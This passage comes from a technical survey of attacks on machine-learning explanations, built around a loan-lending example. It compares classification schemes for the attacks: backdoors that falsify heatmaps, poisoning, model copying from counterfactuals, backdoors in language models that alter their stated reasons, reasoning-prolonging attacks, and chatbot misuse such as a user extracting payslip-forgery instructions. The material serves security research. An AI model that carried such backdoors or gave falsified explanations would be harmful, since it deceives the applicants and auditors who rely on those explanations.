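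According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 15. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the original Act set 2 August 2026 as its starting date. However, the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so it is uncertain whether an applicant can already use Article 86, though the GDPR right applies now.

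### Combining the protections

The lender could train its model with a moderate privacy budget, send each verified applicant one signed counterfactual, limit repeated applications, and keep full records for a regulator to inspect. This would address all three classes of attack, but a patient rival could still copy the model and a dishonest lender could still mislead individual applicants.

The table compares the main protections. "Measured" means that experiments support the entry, and "argued" means that it follows from how the protection works.

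| Protection | Helps | Harms or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Integrity: almost no false heatmaps for correct predictions (measured) | Availability: less accurate decisions (measured). Privacy: training records may be easier to recognise (argued) |
| Differentially private training | Privacy: weaker membership inference for ε = 1 (measured). Integrity: less damage from a single poisoned record (argued) | Availability: less accurate decisions (measured). Privacy: no reliable protection for applicants' attributes (measured). Confidentiality: copying is still possible (argued) |
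| Noise on finished explanations | Privacy: attribute inference often close to guessing (measured) | Integrity: a false report is harder to notice (argued). Availability: explanations may mislead applicants (argued) |
| Private counterfactual generator | Confidentiality: less accurate copies (measured) | Availability: less effective advice on two of three datasets (measured) |
| Withholding explanations | Confidentiality and privacy: no direct access to explanations (argued) | Availability: applicants get no reasons (argued). Confidentiality and privacy: explanations built by the attacker still help (measured) |
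| Access according to role | Confidentiality and privacy: fewer people see the details (argued) | Availability: some legitimate users get less detail (argued) |
| Digital signatures | Integrity: later tampering is detectable (argued) | Integrity: the owner can sign a false explanation (argued) |
| Disclosure to a regulator or court | Integrity: an independent check. Confidentiality and privacy: limited disclosure (both argued) | Availability: applicants may wait longer for an explanation (argued) |

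## Where does the three-way classification break down?

Integrity, availability, and privacy and confidentiality describe the harm an attack does. Many attacks fit easily into one class, but an attack is harder to place if it falsifies every explanation, exposes both the owner and the people in the data, proceeds in several steps, or targets a language model. Some researchers sort attacks by method instead, which reveals differences that the three classes don't show.

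### When every explanation is false

Suppose the lender tells applicants that it measures contributions from a baseline of zero, and an intruder secretly changes the baseline for debt to 0.6. The refused applicant's contributions change from (0.30, −0.48, 0.10) to (0.30, 0, 0.10), so debt seems to have played no part in the refusal. The decisions stay the same, but everyone else's contribution from debt also shifts by 0.48, which makes every explanation false.

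An attack that makes every explanation wrong but normal-looking is an availability attack if the class depends on how many inputs are affected, but an integrity attack if it depends on whether users notice. The two criteria also disagree about one backdoor by Noppel and colleagues, which displays a random-looking pattern when the trigger is present. It affects few inputs, which suggests an integrity attack, but an analyst can see that the explanation is useless, which suggests an availability attack.

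Counting inputs requires an arbitrary cut-off. The retraining by Heo and colleagues falsified more heatmaps on some networks than on others, and it would be odd to put the same attack in two classes for that reason.

Whether users notice the manipulation depends on who they are, and can change over time. A loan officer may eventually wonder why a debt of 0.2 now contributes +0.32 in an applicant's favour. The intruder's integrity attack would then become an availability attack, although the intruder had done nothing new. Many people might never notice. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study by Schneider and colleagues in which manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 crowdworkers, who gave 3,500 answers about whether a model had classified film reviews correctly.

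Papernot and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks from availability attacks by what the attacker wants. Integrity attacks produce outputs the attacker chooses, while availability attacks prevent access to meaningful outputs, for instance by making a self-driving car behave erratically. This suggests classifying attacks on explanations by whether the attacker needs people to keep trusting the explanations. The intruder who hides the role of debt needs that trust, so the attack violates integrity however many applicants it affects. The attacker behind the random pattern wants the analyst to ignore the explanation but believe the prediction, so that attack violates the availability of the explanation and the integrity of the prediction.

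Classifying an attack by the attacker's goal doesn't depend on a cut-off or on when somebody notices, but a defender may not know that goal.

### Should privacy and confidentiality share a class?

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, has a single class for leaks. In a presentation, Vassilev defines this class as learning information about the training data or the model's parameters.

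The main objection to grouping privacy with confidentiality is that the victims differ. A lender can decide how much risk to take with its own model, and might even publish it, but past borrowers have no say in how well the lender protects their records. Grouping the two could also make a system look safer than it is. A lender that watermarked its counterfactuals and limited queries might report that it had dealt with leaks, although both measures mainly protect the lender.

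The argument for keeping privacy and confidentiality in a single class is that a leak of one often leads to a leak of the other. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a copied model can help an attacker recover training data and carry out model inversion. An attacker with a copy can query it without limits or supervision and calculate gradients that the original service never released. For example, a rival who had copied the lender's weights could decode a leaked report about an applicant.

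Copying a model does not always expose its training data. A surrogate trained on the lender's replies may imitate the original model's decisions without reproducing what that model memorised about individual borrowers. A nearest-neighbour classifier, however, consists of its training records, so an exact copy includes the borrowers' data.

Grouping privacy and confidentiality attacks together makes sense for studying how information leaks, because attackers use the same queries and explanations in both. An assessment of the damage should still identify the victim.

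### Attacks in several steps

Suppose the refused applicant copies the lender's decision boundary from a counterfactual, tests false applications on the copy, and gets the loan by declaring a debt of 0.375. Papernot and colleagues describe the general method of testing attack inputs on a substitute model before sending them to the real one.

The first step violates confidentiality and the last violates integrity. Labeling each step in order is more informative than giving the whole attack one label. A label based on the final harm would omit the leak that made the attack possible, and one based on the first step would omit the applicant's goal, since the applicant wants the formula only to get a loan. With each step labeled, the lender could see two places to intervene. It could give less precise counterfactuals or check the declared debt against bank records. The second measure would work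 however the applicant had learned about the model.

An attacker can also poison a model first, which normally counts as an attack on integrity or availability, to make membership inference, a privacy attack, easier. The risks of separate steps do not simply add up, however. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which planting a backdoor made the model harder to copy afterwards.

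Some attack chains stay within one class. Noppel combined poisoned training data, which controlled the prediction, with faint changes to the input, which controlled the explanation. Both steps violate integrity, so the classification does not show that the attacker needs access at two different times.

### Explanations of language models

A language model that sorts texts into categories, as a spam filter does, fits the three-way classification. Sinha and colleagues, whose work Baniecki and Biecek include in their survey, attacked explanations of two language models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, that classified film reviews and news articles. They altered the text to change the explanations produced by integrated gradients and LIME, which is an ordinary integrity attack.

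Attacks on explanations of generated text are harder to classify. Suppose the lender uses a language model to write its refusal letters. "Your debts are too high" and "You owe too much" are different outputs with the same meaning, so researchers must decide which texts count as equivalent before they can say whether an attack preserved the prediction. Each generated token can also have its own set of attributions, one for each input token. A letter of 200 tokens based on a file of 1,000 tokens would have 200,000 attributions, and an attacker might falsify only those for the word "refused".

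A language model can also state its reasons in words. The same network then writes both the decision and the explanation, so there is no separate method g to attack. Each word depends on the words before it, so if the reasons come first, changing them can change the decision. This makes it difficult to alter one without the other. In *When Backdoors Speak*, for instance, backdoors aimed only at the predictions also affected the written explanations.

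Calling such an attack a violation of integrity implies that the explanation was correct before the attack, but a model's stated reasons may never have matched its computation. An auditor can check a LIME explanation by rerunning the method and comparing the results. If an attack changes a model's stated reasons, the auditor can show that they changed but not necessarily that they became less accurate.

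Availability is easier to apply. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* and *ReasoningBomb* describe attacks that prolong a model's reasoning. These attacks fit the definition if the delay or cost makes the service unusable. But a large provider might absorb the extra computation without any user noticing. The damage is then purely financial, and none of the three classes describes it well.

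For generative AI, NIST adds a class called misuse, which Vassilev defines as deliberately getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. If a user persuades the lender's chatbot to explain how to forge a payslip, the explanation may be accurate, the service still works, and no secret has leaked. The harm comes from giving the user a correct explanation they should not have received.

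### Sorting by what the attacker changes

Baniecki and Biecek classify attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or both. Of the 25 works in their main table of attacks, 13 change the data, six change the model and three change both. One changes the explanation, and two change nothing.

They write each attack as a change and its consequences, which distinguishes cases that the word "poisoning" can blur. If the attacker alters the training data X, the model changes too:

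X → X′ and therefore f → f′, so that g(f, X) ≠ g(f′, X)

If the attacker alters only the data used to compute the explanation, the model stays the same:

X → X′, so that g(f, X) ≠ g(f, X′)

Both are integrity attacks if people still trust the result. But in the second case, which includes the lender's changed baseline, an auditor who examined only the model would find nothing wrong.

Only Lakkaraju and Bastani's work changes the explanation itself. They wrote several sets of rules to explain a model for bail decisions, and each set closely matched the model's predictions. This was possible because features were correlated, so a rule about one feature could often replace a rule about another. People trusted the model less when the rules mentioned race or gender, and more when they mentioned features relevant to bail.

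Baniecki and Biecek also match attacks with defences, and they found no clear defence against backdoors or data poisoning. Sorting attacks only by the three standard classes would not have shown this gap, because defences against other integrity attacks already existed. Kadir and colleagues have since published a way to repair some backdoored networks.

The scheme's weakness is its limited coverage of leaks. The two works that change nothing are on membership inference, and the table marks their type of change with a dash. Model extraction does not appear.

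### Sorting by access and by what stays the same

Noppel and Wressnegger describe each attack on explanations in three ways.

- Access: the attacker can manipulate the input, the model or the whole system. Someone who controls the system can replace the explanation method or simply overwrite its output.
- What the attack preserves: it can change the explanation and keep the prediction, change the prediction and keep the explanation, or change both.
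- How targeted it is: a targeted attack produces one fixed explanation, such as a square, for every input. An untargeted attack makes the explanation as different as possible from the original. A semi-targeted attack calculates a new explanation from each original one, for example by inverting the heatmap.

In his thesis, Noppel adds access to the training data as a separate category. He points out that controlling the system is not always more powerful than this access, because an attacker who can overwrite every output may still be unable to change the victim's training data. He also adds attacks that change the explanation regardless of the prediction.

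These categories separate attacks that would all count as integrity violations, such as altering a single input and manipulating the model. The degree of targeting may affect how easily an attack is detected. If every explanation shows the same square, anyone who compares two of them should be suspicious, but inverted heatmaps differ from image to image.

Noppel and Wressnegger's scheme, like Baniecki and Biecek's, has no category for leaks. Noppel and Wressnegger state that preserving both the prediction and the explanation "is not an attack", but someone who copies a model by sending ordinary queries leaves both unchanged.

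### Why robustness goals can conflict

Noppel and Wressnegger also compare the ways researchers define a robust explanation. Each definition combines a restriction, which determines the pairs of inputs to compare, with a constraint on how much their explanations may differ. The restriction may require the two inputs to be close together, to have the same prediction, or both. The constraint may require identical explanations, allow a fixed difference ε, or allow a difference proportional to the distance between the inputs:

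D( g(f, x), g(f, x′) ) ≤ K × d(x, x′)

Here D measures the difference between explanations and d the distance between inputs. With straight-line distances, the lender's contributions satisfy this constraint for K = 0.8, the size of the largest weight. For example, lowering debt from 0.6 to 0.375 moves the input by 0.225 and changes the explanation by 0.8 × 0.225 = 0.18. The constraint also limits how much the explanations of nearby inputs can differ, because two applications at most δ apart have explanations at most Kδ apart.

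Researchers have defined "attributional robustness" differently. Wang and colleagues used it for the proportional constraint, while Ivankay and colleagues used it to mean that nearby inputs with the same prediction have similar explanations, so a model could meet one definition but not the other.

The definitions can also conflict, because a rule that stops one attacker may help another.

1. The defender expects someone to change the explanation and keep the prediction, so the rule requires similar explanations for nearby inputs with the same prediction.
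2. An attacker who changes both escapes this rule, because the predictions differ. The defender extends the rule to all nearby inputs.
3. An attacker who changes the prediction and keeps the explanation now benefits, because the rule demands similar explanations. The defender adds a rule that the explanation must change noticeably whenever the prediction does.
4. An attacker who wants a different prediction and does not mind what the new explanation looks like can satisfy the added rule easily.

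The rules in steps 2 and 3 are hard to satisfy together near a decision boundary. For example, two loan applicants both have 0.5 for income and 0.5 for years in the job. One has a debt of 0.376 and scores −0.0008, so the lender refuses. The other has a debt of 0.374, scores +0.0008 and gets the loan. Debt contributes about −0.301 to the first score and −0.299 to the second. These contributions are almost identical, which satisfies the rule in step 2 but breaks the one in step 3, even though both explanations are correct.

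In the Karlsruhe experiments on adversarial training, X-TRADES stopped attacks that produced false heatmaps for correct predictions, but not attacks on both the prediction and the heatmap. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far such goals conflict in general. A claim that a system is "robust" means little unless it specifies the attacker's goal.

### Combining harm and method

The table applies each scheme to two attacks from earlier sections: the full-disguise backdoor by Noppel and colleagues, and copying a model from its counterfactuals.

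| Scheme | Full-disguise backdoor | Copying a model from counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Three classes of harm | Integrity | Confidentiality |
| Role of the explanation (Pachl and colleagues) | Target | Tool |
| What the attacker changes (Baniecki and Biecek) | Data and model | Not listed; nothing changes |
| Access (Noppel and Wressnegger) | Model and input | No category; queries are enough |
| What stays the same (Noppel and Wressnegger) | Explanation | Prediction and explanation, so not an attack |
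| How targeted (Noppel and Wressnegger) | One chosen class; no new explanation to target | Does not apply |
| Direction (*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*) | Data to model | Model to model |

The three classes name the harm an attack does, and most of the other schemes describe its method, so a full description can include both. The backdoor violates the integrity of the prediction, requires access to the model and the input, and preserves the explanation. The copying attack violates the owner's confidentiality, requires only queries, and uses the explanation as a tool.

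Security researchers already classify attacks by more than the property they violate. According to the OECD, the NIST taxonomy also sorts them by the attacker's capabilities, access and knowledge. Barreno and colleagues did something similar with their three axes.

Even when the schemes are combined, a precise description of the method does not determine whether a universally false explanation violates integrity or availability, and misuse still needs its own class.

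The method alone is not enough either, because people can use the same technique without meaning any harm. Some developers train image classifiers with an extra penalty that pushes the explanation towards the object and away from the background, hoping that the model will learn to rely on the object. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles an attack on the model. They warn that it might accidentally falsify the explanations, so that the model still relies on the background but the explanations no longer show it.
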